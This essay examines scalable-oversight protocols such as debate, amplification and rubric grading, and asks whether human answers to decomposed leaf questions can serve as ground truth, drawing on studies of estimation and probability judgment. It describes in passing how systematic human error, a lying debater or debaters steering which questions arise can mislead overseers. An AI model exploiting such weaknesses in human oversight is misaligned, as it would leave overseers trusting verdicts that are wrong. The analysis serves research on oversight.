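# How breaking a question into parts changes the accuracy of human answers used as ground truth

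## Leaf questions and what oversight protocols assume about them

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on work that people cannot efficiently judge for themselves. Most proposed solutions rely on decomposition. They split one hard question (the root question) into several narrower ones, ask people the narrowest (the leaf questions), and combine the answers by a stated rule (the recombination rule). Developers then treat people's answers as ground truth, which here means the answers they train or grade a system against, whether or not those answers are correct.

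Psychologists, survey researchers and people who run data annotation projects have long studied how splitting a question into parts changes people's answers. Most of that work is not about AI, but it is relevant to whether leaf answers are as reliable as oversight protocols assume.

### Four protocols that end in narrow questions

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists several reasons people may be unable to check AI outputs: the material may be very technical, like machine code, or highly complex, like a corporate network, or its effects may be delayed, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that a person reading a program often cannot tell whether it will run.

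*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, in which two AI systems argue for rival answers and a human judge picks the winner. In its example, about where to go on vacation, one system names Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until it reaches a statement that the judge can assess correctly. The judge then rules on passport processing times without reviewing everything in favour of Alaska or Bali.

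*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced iterated amplification. A person breaks a question into subquestions, copies of an AI system answer them, the person combines the answers, and developers train the system to reproduce the result. The cycle then repeats with the improved system. A question about a hundred-page design document, for example, can be split until each subquestion depends only on isolated facts from the document, so nobody has to read it in full.

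Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, which trains AI assistants on narrow evaluation tasks so that they can help a person evaluate something larger. For example, an assistant would help a person judge an AI-written fantasy novel by summarising the plot, checking the spelling and assessing how the prose flows. The assistant learns each of these smaller tasks from human feedback.

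Rubric grading is the simplest of the four. Someone writes a list of criteria for a good response, a judge marks each one, and the score is a weighted sum. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call a criterion "atomic" if the judge decides only whether something is true, not to what degree. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for finance and law, experts wrote criteria of this kind and gave each a weight between −10 and 10. *ProfBench* (2025) has only 80 tasks but 7,347 pairs of a response and a criterion, each a separate question for the judge. AI models now do much of the marking, and expert verdicts are used to check them.

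### A running example

A reviewer must decide whether an AI-written summary of a long medical trial report describes the drug's harms fairly. The report (an imaginary one) runs to 300 pages. Of 400 patients, half took the drug and half a placebo; 30 withdrew from the drug group and 12 from the placebo group. The summary calls the drug "well tolerated" and leaves the withdrawals out. The reviewer has an hour, which is not enough to read the report, so someone draws up a tree:

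```
ROOT: Does the summary describe the drug's harms fairly?
|
+-- Is it fair about withdrawals from the trial?
|     +-- LEAF (check of fact):
|     |     How many patients withdrew from each group?
|     +-- LEAF (estimate):
|     |     How likely is it that the drug caused the extra withdrawals?
|     +-- LEAF (evaluative judgment):
|           Is it misleading to leave the withdrawals out?
|
+-- Is it fair about liver damage?   (the same three kinds of leaf)
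|
+-- Is it fair about deaths?         (the same three kinds of leaf)
```

The recombination rule could count the summary as unfair about a harm if the harm was more common in the drug group, the drug more likely than not caused the difference, and the summary's treatment of the harm is misleading. The summary would be fair overall if it is unfair about none of the harms.

The three leaves under withdrawals require quite different work from the reviewer. Counting withdrawals is a factual check, since anyone who finds the table in the report can read off 30 and 12. The question about cause requires estimating a probability (in other cases, a quantity). No table contains the answer, so the reviewer has to weigh the placebo comparison, the reasons patients gave for leaving and the record of similar drugs. Whether the omission misleads is an evaluative judgment. It depends on what readers of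 the summary would come to believe and how much that matters, and two careful reviewers who agree on every number may still disagree.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for treating the recombined answer as ground truth needs three premises:

1. **Division.** The leaf questions can replace the root question without loss.
2. **Answering.** People answer the leaf questions correctly, apart from random error.
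3. **Recombination.** Correct leaf answers, combined by the rule, give a correct root answer.

If all three hold, reviewers who have never read the 300 pages can determine whether the summary is fair. But any one can fail while the other two hold.

Dividing the question fails if the drug also causes depression, the report mentions this only in an appendix, and no branch of the tree covers it. The verdict could then be wrong even if every leaf answer is right. Leike and colleagues write that the decomposition "needs to be exhaustive" because an AI system in training may push any aspect that nobody assesses in an arbitrary direction. A summarising system rewarded only on withdrawals, liver damage and deaths loses no reward by leaving out depression. They suggest having one AI system propose the decomposition and another look for what it omits.

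Christiano and colleagues require less of subanswers. In iterated amplification, subanswers only have to help a little, because the person and the copies together need only do better than a single copy would alone. That standard is sensible for a training method that improves by small steps, but it is much lower than the standard for ground truth, since a result can meet it and still be wrong.

Recombination fails when the rule doesn't fit the question. Suppose the summary slightly understates ten harms, none of them badly enough to mislead by itself. Under a rule that a summary is fair overall if it is fair about each harm, this one passes, but readers still come away thinking the drug is much safer than it is. The usual rubric score, a weighted sum, carries a similar risk. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that such a sum assumes each criterion contributes independently and linearly. A rule that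 treats leaves as independent can also produce an overconfident total when their evidence is correlated.

The founding experiments mostly took the answering of leaf questions for granted. Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A hand-coded algorithm replaced the person and immediately received the correct answer whenever it asked a question at the bottom of the tree. The researchers acknowledge that these experiments do not address whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The debate experiment of Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits and a classifier instead of a human judge. These simplifications are reasonable for a first test of a training method, but the experiments give no evidence on how well people answer leaf questions.

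### Random and systematic error

The answering premise makes an exception for random error because this error differs from judge to judge, so averaging the answers reduces it. Averaging does not reduce systematic error, which judges share.

Take the estimate leaf. Let *t* be the right answer, *b* the error that all reviewers share, and *s* the typical size (the standard deviation) of the error peculiar to each reviewer. If the individual errors are independent and centred on zero, the expected squared error of the average of *n* reviewers is

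*b*² + *s*²/*n*

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks toward zero while the first stays the same. Suppose the evidence in the report supports a 60% probability that the drug caused the extra withdrawals, and individual reviewers typically miss by 20 percentage points in either direction. With no shared error, a panel of 100 would typically miss by 2 points. Now suppose the report describes every side effect as "mild", and the word lowers every reviewer's estimate by 15 points. One reviewer then typically misses by 25 points, and the panel of 100 by a little over 15. A panel of 10,000 would hardly do better. Its answers would be consistently close to 45%, on the wrong side of the recombination rule's "more likely than not" threshold.

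Yes-or-no leaves behave the same way under majority voting. If each reviewer independently has a 60% chance of answering correctly, a majority of 101 reviewers is correct about 98% of the time. If people tend to get the question wrong and each reviewer has only a 40% chance, the majority is correct about 2% of the time. This is Condorcet's jury theorem. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) draws the same conclusion from it, that voting can strengthen weakly good judgments but also make weakly bad ones worse.

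The same arithmetic appears in work on AI judges. *RAR^2* (2026), on rubric grading in training, observes that the standard method treats each verdict as free of noise. Averaging several independent verdicts on one criterion divides the judge's noise by the number of verdicts, but it doesn't change the stable part of the verdict or correct any error there.

In a later post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving notes that the questions to humans in theoretical models of debate typically sit at the leaves of the tree. A protocol can overcome noise in the answers by sampling enough of them, but it has to ask different questions to overcome systematic error. This is harder when nobody knows which questions people get wrong, or when the debaters influence which questions come up.

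### Accuracy, agreement and coherence

Accuracy is the hardest of these three properties to measure, because measuring it requires a record of the correct answers. Researchers therefore often report agreement, which means that different judges give the same answer, or coherence, which means that one person's answers are consistent with one another and obey the rules of probability.

Suppose three reviewers estimate how likely it is that the drug caused the extra withdrawals and, separately, how likely it is that something else did. The evidence supports 60% and 40%. Two reviewers answer 20% and 80%. Their answers agree and are coherent, since they add up to 100%, but each estimate is off by 40 percentage points. The third reviewer answers 60% and 50%. These answers differ from the other reviewers' and are incoherent, since they add up to 110%, but they are by far the most accurate.

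Real judges often don't even agree with each other. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports agreement between human raters who scored student writing against separate criteria. Agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and only 5 of 31 in economics, so narrowing the question evidently did not make the answer obvious. The paper also cautions against reading too much into such figures, because adding a rater more accurate than the existing ones would lower agreement.

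In experiments, AI judges have become more consistent without becoming more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had an editor model rewrite the rubric clauses that a panel of five AI judges disagreed about most. On one of three datasets, the judges then agreed with each other more but came no closer to human ratings. *RAR^2* found that greedy decoding, which removes the randomness from a model's choice of words, made an AI judge more consistent with itself but lowered its agreement with experts by more than 15%. These results show that repeatable verdicts are poor evidence of correct ones. They don't show that people behave the same way, because the experiments tested models and used agreement with human judgments as a stand-in for accuracy.

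### Doubts about the answering premise

Irving and Askell argued early on that AI safety needed social scientists because people would not give reliably correct answers in all cases. They gave four reasons to expect this. People have cognitive and ethical biases. They lack domain knowledge; for example, deciding whether an injury counts as malpractice may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. They have limited capacity to think through a large problem. And what counts as correct may depend on the community.

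Decomposition helps with some of these much more than others. It helps most directly with limited capacity, since a reviewer who cannot take in 300 pages can take in one table. It may help with missing knowledge if each leaf goes to someone with the right training. There is no obvious reason it should remove a bias, since the word "mild" can mislead a reviewer on a single leaf just as it can on the whole report.

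Irving and Askell also described their own informal trials, in which experts debated theoretical computer science in front of laypeople. In the first trial, even the layperson who had been present throughout picked the lying debater as the honest one because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. This is an anecdote, but the mistake is exactly the kind that the answering premise rules out. Irving and Askell also asked social scientists to study which questions people are better at answering, so that developers could switch to the more reliable formulations.

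AISI's agenda continues their work and calls the problem "systematic human error". It lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources, and proposes research on how to design evaluation to minimize their effects. Several of its proposed studies combine raters' answers, for instance by pooling them or weighting them by confidence. Pooling reduces random error. Confidence weighting can reduce shared error only if people are less confident where they are wrong. Other proposals, such as giving raters more time or letting them talk before they answer, might change what people think, and so have a better chance of correcting shared error.

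The agenda assumes that an AI output has a quality one could in theory know, even if nobody can see it immediately. This is plainly true for the number of withdrawals. The truth is harder to define for the misleading omission, but one option is to compare what readers of the summary believe about the drug with what readers of the full report believe.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) is the most direct challenge to the premise. In it, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that current protocols assume a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. The paper is about research into whether an advanced AI system is safe. One subtask in such research might be to decide how relevant a particular experiment is to whether the next system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Splitting the larger question does not remove that judgment call. Experts will disagree about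 it, and a mistake could invalidate any safety assessment that cites the experiment. The evaluative leaf in the medical example has the same problem, and the estimate of cause has it to a slightly lesser degree.

Bowkis and colleagues reply that decomposition is still useful as long as each subtask is easier for people to judge correctly than the main task. This is a fair defence, and the running example seems to meet the condition. Judging one omission with the relevant table at hand is surely easier than judging the fairness of a summary of 300 pages. But the defence gives up the answering premise as stated, because people can still answer an easier question incorrectly. Easier subtasks are a reason to expect some benefit from splitting, provided that the errors in many leaves don't add up to more than the error in one overall verdict. Bowkis and colleagues say it is an open question whether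 subtasks in alignment research meet even the weaker condition of being easier to judge than the whole. To study this, they suggest tasks that an expert can judge easily and a layperson cannot, so that the layperson's answers can be scored against the expert's verdict.

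## Estimating a quantity from its parts

Suppose the reviewer of the drug trial also wants to know how many people in the country would stop taking the drug each year because of its side effects. Hardly anyone could answer that directly, but the number equals the number of people with the illness, times the share who would start on the drug, times the share of those who would stop because of side effects. The reviewer could estimate the last share at 9%, since 15% of patients withdrew from the trial's drug group and 6% from its placebo group. In this method, called algorithmic decomposition, people estimate the components and a fixed formula combines them.

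Estimating a quantity from its parts is the best case for splitting a question. If the formula is a true identity, the division and recombination premises hold by arithmetic, and only the answering premise is in doubt. Researchers can also look up the right answer in an almanac, so they can measure accuracy rather than just agreement. The leaves are all estimates, of quantities in most experiments and of probabilities in a few.

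Combining the parts with a formula is an advantage in itself. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked people how likely it was that three independent events would all happen. Fewer than half consistently kept their answers at or below the probability of the least likely event, and the group greatly overestimated overall. If people instead estimate the three probabilities and multiply them with a calculator, the result can't be higher than their lowest estimate.

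### Guessing almanac figures

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 business students to estimate up to five quantities. In order of expected difficulty, these were the number of families in the United States (57 million), high-school dropouts in 1969 (2.69 million), packs of Polaroid colour film used in a year (51 million), pounds of tobacco grown in a year (1.8 billion) and postcards that Philadelphia pupils sent in for a radio contest (66.5 million). In each class, a random half of the students answered directly and the rest answered component questions. Two of the researchers and another professor had written the component questions without knowing the true figures.

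For the film problem, students estimated the population, the average family size, the percentage of families with a camera, the percentage of those with a Polaroid, the number of packs each owner used and the percentage of film that was colour. The writers chose parts that people know something about, and they relied heavily on percentages because a percentage must fall between 0 and 100. The parts leave out film used by businesses, so the division premise is only approximately true here.

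Error is measured by dividing the larger of the estimate and the truth by the smaller. If the truth is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 both score 5, and a perfect answer scores 1. In 13 comparisons across three groups of students, splitting the question gave a lower median error in 11, significantly so in nine, and a slightly higher one in only one (6.0 against 5.9). On the tobacco problem, 64% of direct answers were off by a factor of ten or more, against 20% of answers built from parts.

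Armstrong and colleagues compared errors by subtracting one error ratio from the other, and by that measure splitting helped most on the hardest problems. In one group, it cut the median error on the postcard problem from a factor of 831 to a factor of 148, which is still far too large for the answer to serve as ground truth. The gains look more modest if one ratio is divided by the other. Splitting cut the postcard error to about a fifth in that group and to about half in another.

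MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a similar study with 16 problems in 1988. MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed the data in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), sorting the problems by the size of the true answer and by how much people disagreed about it. Six problems, such as the amount of mail that post offices handle, had answers of more than seven digits and wide disagreement. For these, direct estimates were off by a factor of 99, and estimates built from parts were off by a factor of 3. For five problems with smaller answers and little disagreement, such as the number of physicians, splitting the question raised the error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

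MacGregor and Armstrong calculated the factor of 99 by comparing the geometric mean of everyone's estimates with the truth, so it is not the error of a typical individual. Random error largely cancels in such a mean, so most of the remaining error was systematic. Splitting the question removed most of it, which adding more reviewers could not have done. This is probably the best evidence in the literature for splitting an estimate.

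They think this happens because people have no feel for very large numbers and fall back on one that sounds more reasonable. As an example, they note that the 1975 article originally gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. The error got through proofreading, and other papers repeated it without question.

### Where splitting made estimates worse

MacGregor and Armstrong tested this idea with 280 people recruited through a university newspaper, whom they randomly assigned to answer directly or in parts. They collected 1,078 estimates on ten problems. The table gives the average (geometric mean) error ratio for each problem.

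| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct error | Split error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
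| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| World wheat harvest, bushels | 4.24 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Splitting helped on five of the six large quantities and hurt on three of the four small ones. The paper describes the gain on the large ones as roughly 20-fold, but that figure is the median of the differences between the two columns. Dividing one column by the other gives a median improvement of about fourfold, and on the small quantities a median worsening of about 1.5-fold. (The split error for car accidents is probably a misprint. The quartiles that the paper reports for the same estimates imply an average error of at least 2.7. The gain is huge either way.)

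MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting a question improves estimates only for extreme and uncertain quantities. The evidence that it helps with those is good, but the evidence that it does harm elsewhere is thinner. Argentine immigration is the only small quantity that, taken by itself, was estimated significantly worse with splitting, and the coin was estimated significantly better. They also changed their definition of an extreme number from more than seven digits to seven or more after looking at the older data. Under the original definition, the area of the United States, one of the biggest successes for splitting, would not have counted as extreme.

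People found the parts no easier to estimate than the whole, which is a simpler explanation of the failures and fits them better. The decompositions for Argentine immigrants and for bank failures both included the population of the United States, so the other parts had to reduce a number in the hundreds of millions to a few thousand. People misjudged even the population, by a median factor of 1.97 in one problem and 1.42 in the other. For Argentine immigrants, estimates of each part varied as much from person to person as direct estimates of the answer did. According to the paper, *TV Guide* was the one large quantity on which splitting did worse for the same reason, as people did not estimate its parts more accurately.

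### How errors combine in a product

A little mathematics shows how much easier the parts must be. Let *e* be the base-10 logarithm of an estimate divided by the truth, so that *e* = 1 means ten times too high and *e* = −1 ten times too low. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If the estimate is a product of three parts, its log error is therefore the sum *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃, and

Var(*e*) = Var(*e*₁) + Var(*e*₂) + Var(*e*₃) + 2[Cov(*e*₁,*e*₂) + Cov(*e*₁,*e*₃) + Cov(*e*₂,*e*₃)]

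The variance of the log error is the sum of the component variances plus twice the covariances. A covariance is positive when people who guess too high on one part tend to guess too high on another.

Suppose direct estimates of the number of people who would stop taking the drug have a base-10 log error with a standard deviation (SD) of 1.0, so a typical person misses by a factor of 10. Estimates of each of the three components have an SD of 0.4, or a factor of 2.5. If the errors are independent, the log error of the product has a variance of 3 × 0.16 = 0.48 and an SD of 0.69, or a factor of about 5, so splitting the question is more accurate than estimating directly. If each pair of errors instead has a correlation of 0.8, each covariance is 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.128. The variance then rises to 0.48 + 6 × 0.128 = 1.25 and the SD to 1.12, so splitting is less accurate, even though each component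 is still far easier to estimate than the whole.

Decomposition can also be less accurate than direct estimation when the components' errors are independent, if people know the quantity fairly well. For example, if errors on a log scale have an SD of 0.4 for the direct estimate and 0.3 for each of three components, the product of the components has an SD of 0.52.

| Quantity | Direct SD | SD of each part | Correlation | SD of the product | Better method |
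|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.69 | Splitting |
| Unfamiliar | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.12 | Direct |
| Familiar | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.52 | Direct |

Splitting a question therefore doesn't improve accuracy if each part is only somewhat easier to estimate than the whole. With three equally hard parts and independent errors, the SD of each part's error must be below about 58% of the direct estimate's. In the unfamiliar case, splitting stops helping once the correlation between the parts' errors passes about 0.54. Positively correlated errors do less harm in formulas that divide, because the covariance between the numerator and denominator is subtracted. Someone who overestimates both the population and the average family size may still get the number of families about right.

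Under the formula, two changes would also reduce the error. The first is to look up a part instead of asking for it. If the reviewer takes the 9% from the trial as given, only two uncertain parts remain, and even at a correlation of 0.8 the SD drops from 1.12 to 0.76, which is again lower than the SD of the direct estimate. The second is to ask a different person for each part. If the correlation comes from individual habits, such as a general tendency to guess high, this brings the SD back to 0.69.

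This second repair does not remove an error that everybody shares, and when components are multiplied, their shared log errors add up. In MacGregor and Armstrong's example, two components that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high. With three such components, it would be 73% too high.

In their own data, half the direct estimates of men's trousers lay between 1 million and 100 million pairs, while half the split estimates lay between about 120 million and 3.4 billion. The true number was 124 million. The split estimates were somewhat better on average, but most were too high, whereas most direct estimates were too low. At least three-quarters of the split estimates for shoes, wheat and Argentine immigrants were also too high.

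### Probabilities built from other probabilities

A probability can also be estimated from parts, usually with the law of total probability. To estimate the probability of *A*, a person chooses a related event *B*, judges how likely *A* is if *B* is true and if *B* is false, and averages the two answers, weighting each by the chance of that condition. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) derived an expression for the random error of the combined probability in terms of the characteristics of the component answers. They expressed the result as a percentage change from the error of a direct answer. An analyst can use such an expression to decide which splits are worth making.

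Breaking a question into parts can reduce error when the combined answer is a weighted average, because the parts' random errors partly cancel. In the drug trial, let *A* be that the drug caused the extra withdrawals and *B* that most patients who left the drug group blamed side effects. Suppose the evidence supports a 50% chance of *B*, a 70% chance of *A* if *B* is true and a 50% chance of *A* if *B* is false. The combined answer averages the two conditional chances of *A*, weighted by the chance that *B* is true or false: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%. If a reviewer typically misses each of the three numbers by 20 points, independently, the combined answer typically misses by about 16 points, compared with 20 for a direct answer. Multiplying the parts together doesn't cancel errors in this way, because every part's error counts in full.

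Systematic error does not shrink in this way when the answers are combined. If the word "mild" lowers both conditional answers by 15 points, the combined answer also falls by 15 points.

Experiments have found that splitting of this kind helps. In two experiments, Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, asked graduate business students 32 general knowledge questions. They gave the questionnaire more than once to measure each student's consistency, and scored accuracy with a quadratic rule, which penalises the squared distance between the stated probability and the true answer. Answers built from conditional probabilities were more consistent and more accurate than direct ones. The researchers attribute this to random errors cancelling out and to the combination producing fewer overly extreme probabilities. If people generally lean towards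 extremes, the second effect also corrects a systematic error.

Both the choice of *B* and the number of such events matter. In *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis*, Andradóttir and Bier (1998) found that when people can estimate the chances of the conditioning events fairly precisely, good splits resemble good strata in a survey sample, which differ a lot from each other and vary little inside. Earlier analyses had assumed that the component estimates stay equally precise however many events one adds. In *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997), the same researchers call this assumption unreasonable and, for some quantities, mathematically impossible. When they let precision vary with the number of events, they found that splitting never helps in some cases, always helps in others, and sometimes helps only when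 the number of events is close to some optimum.

A more recent argument for splitting is weaker than it looks. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues estimate the chance of an attack from assessments of the attacker's costs, gains and prospects. In their simulation, this estimate had a variance of about 0.00002, against 0.056 for a direct one. But they used 10,000 random draws, and estimating a probability of two-thirds from that many draws gives a variance of about 0.00002 through sampling noise alone. The comparison is therefore not evidence that the expert's assessments were any good.

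Another rule forecasters often use is to multiply the probabilities of the conditions an event requires. The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* looked for tests of this method and found few. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that few studies had compared forecasts built from parts with those of a control group forecasting the whole. The successes they list involve other kinds of decomposition, such as estimating the trend and the seasonal pattern of a sales series separately. The post originally had a more negative title, but its author changed it after a reader pointed out that the evidence against the method was just as weak.

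### Ranges that stay too narrow

Splitting a question into parts does little to help people judge how far to trust an estimate used as ground truth. In the ten-problem experiment, people who answered directly expected 39% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but 11% did. People who answered in parts expected 33%, and 9% did. They were slightly less overconfident, mainly because the extra work seems to have made them less sure of themselves, but they were no more likely to be close to the truth. The large gains in the table came from reducing very large errors, which doesn't help a reviewer who needs a figure to within 10%.

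Connolly and Dean (1997), in *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, studied ranges more directly, using a real-world work task. Advanced programming students estimated how long they would take to finish whole software projects and their subtasks, giving distributions rather than single numbers. Almost half of the actual times fell in the 1% tails of these distributions, which the students had considered nearly impossible. Some students were too optimistic and others too pessimistic, but nearly all gave ranges that were much too narrow.

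Splitting the project into subtasks did not correct the students' overly narrow ranges, and neither did rewording the questions, reordering them or training the students in estimation. A procedure that pushed students to set generous upper and lower limits on what was plausible did help. Connolly and Dean attributed the narrow ranges to people thinking of some of the ways a project could go and stopping too early. That would explain why splitting failed, since a student can stop too early on each subtask just as easily. A leaf question that calls for a range probably needs its own prompt to think about extremes, whatever the size of the task.

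### Deciding whether to split

MacGregor and Armstrong turned their results into a procedure for deciding when to split a question. The researcher first asks people how much they know about the quantity, and considers splitting only if they feel unsure. The researcher then puts the direct question to about 20 people, and continues only if the geometric mean of the top quarter of answers has at least seven digits. The next step is to compare the spread (interquartile range) of the answers to the direct question, the answers for each component and the recombined estimates. If the direct answers spread less, the researcher uses the direct question, and otherwise splits it.

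The last step relies on agreement as a sign of accuracy, which fails badly for one question in the paper's own data. For car accidents, the middle half of the direct estimates spanned a factor of about 15, compared with about 50 for the split estimates. The procedure would therefore choose the direct question, even though its answers were off by a factor of 93. The direct estimates agreed more closely because most of them were far too low.

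MacGregor (2001), in *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, gives looser rules. He recommends splitting a quantity when it is highly uncertain, for instance when it runs into the millions or comes in an unfamiliar unit, but only if people can estimate the components "more accurately or more confidently than the target". He advises being especially wary of correlated errors when the components are multiplied. If possible, he also recommends averaging several estimates of each component and trying several decompositions of the same quantity.

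These rules are sensible, but confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy here because people were so overconfident with both methods. The most valuable suggestion for an overseer is to use several decompositions. Unlike a larger panel, a second formula with different components may err in a different direction. The trouser estimates show that even a direct estimate and a split one can err on opposite sides. A large gap between two methods means that at least one of them is off, and an overseer can see that gap without knowing the true answer.

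Baron (1991) suggests more generally, in *When does algorithmic decomposition help?*, that decomposition is a way of extending thinking, so it helps when people would otherwise think poorly but may hinder them when they would think well enough without it. This fits the question about the number of presidents, where direct answers were already within about 23% and three extra estimates could hardly improve them.

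and in fact the split answers were slightly worse. Baron also suspects that splitting helps decisions more than it helps numerical estimates.

Splitting a question poorly can make answers less accurate. The review by Lawrence and colleagues cites Goodwin and Wright's warning that this may happen when the parts are less familiar or psychologically more complex than the whole, or when the number of questions tires people out. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* also warns that "dogmatic decompositions" which sacrifice conceptual simplicity can lead to worse conclusions than direct judgment.

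In nearly all of these experiments, researchers carefully wrote the decomposition and participants only filled in the numbers. An overseer may have to write the decomposition too. Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 students who broke down two problems themselves with 11 who received ready-made decompositions. The students who made their own did worse on both problems. The differences were not statistically significant, but with groups this small, only a very large difference would have been.

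## Unpacking and subadditivity in probability judgments

Another way to split a question about an event is to list the ways it could have happened. If the drug caused the extra withdrawals, the main reason was nausea, dizziness, headaches or some other side effect. The last option makes the list complete, and only one option can be the main reason, so the probability that the drug caused the withdrawals is the sum of the four probabilities. The division and recombination premises therefore hold exactly, and only the answering premise can fail.

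That premise is doubtful for probability estimates. When people judge the parts of an event separately, their estimates usually add up to much more than their estimate for the whole event, a pattern psychologists call subadditivity. Even naming the parts within a single question, called unpacking, can change the answer. Suppose the evidence in the trial report supports a 40% chance that the drug was responsible, made up of 10% for each of the four side effects. If reviewers put each part at 15%, the total is 60%, above the recombination rule's "more likely than not" threshold. Adding more reviewers would not help, because they share the error.

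### Support theory

The standard account comes from Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*. Their central idea is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" describe the same event, but people may judge them differently. In the theory, each description *A* has a support *s*(*A*), which is the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. According to Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, support may come from data, such as the homicide rate, or from an impression, such as how much someone resembles a typical engineering student. If exactly one of *A* and *B* is true, the judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

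*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)]

A packed description leaves its components unnamed, and an unpacked one lists them. For an event with components *A*₁ and *A*₂, the theory assumes that

*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁ or *A*₂) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂)

The first inequality, implicit subadditivity, means that naming an event's components never lowers its support and may raise it. The second, explicit subadditivity, means that the components get at least as much total support when people judge them one at a time as when they judge the named list as a whole. Tversky and Koehler treated the second as an equality, and Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed it to an inequality in 1997.

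Suppose someone judges how likely it is that a randomly chosen person will die of natural causes. Natural causes have a support of 70 and all other causes 30, so the answer is 0.70. If the question instead lists "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause", the three components might have supports of 35, 30 and 25. These total 90, so the answer rises to 90/(90 + 30) = 0.75, although the event is the same.

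Now suppose the person answers a separate question about each component. The alternative to heart disease is cancer, other natural causes and unnatural causes. Considered one by one, these would have a total support of 30 + 25 + 30 = 85, but packed together as "something other than heart disease", they get only 55. The alternatives to cancer and to other natural causes lose support in the same way.

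| Question | Support | Support for the alternative | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |
| Heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause | 90 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Heart disease | 35 | 55 | 0.39 |
| Cancer | 30 | 60 | 0.33 |
| Some other natural cause | 25 | 65 | 0.28 |

The last three answers sum to 1.00, so a rule that adds them implies that nobody ever dies in an accident.

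The probabilities people give to a hypothesis and its complement should still sum to 100%. Someone who gives natural causes 70% should give all other causes 30%, because both questions compare the support for the same two hypotheses. The total should be the same whether or not the question names heart disease and cancer. An overseer who checks only that the answers to a question and its opposite sum to 100% would therefore miss the effect of the wording.

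### Physicians and search planners

Rottenstreich and Tversky tested implicit subadditivity with a criminal trial. One group judged how likely it was that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict, and another how likely it was that it would end in a not-guilty verdict or a hung jury. The second group gave higher probabilities, perhaps because the first group did not think of a hung jury. Naming the two kinds of killer also raised the judged probability of death from homicide. But the effect is not dependable, since Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted it three times and found it twice, as Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) point out in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*.

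Explicit subadditivity is much larger, and experts show it too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a 67-year-old retired farmer with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician judged the probability of only one outcome. The average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of these must happen, yet the answers total 164%. Forgetfulness is an unlikely explanation, since physicians know that a patient might live for another five years. They seem instead to have given too little weight to the outcomes their question didn't name.

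The researchers tested a simpler explanation, that people overestimate whatever a question asks about, by giving the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay, and half judged the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. Support theory predicts a total of about 100%, whereas a general tendency to overestimate would have pushed the total above 100%.

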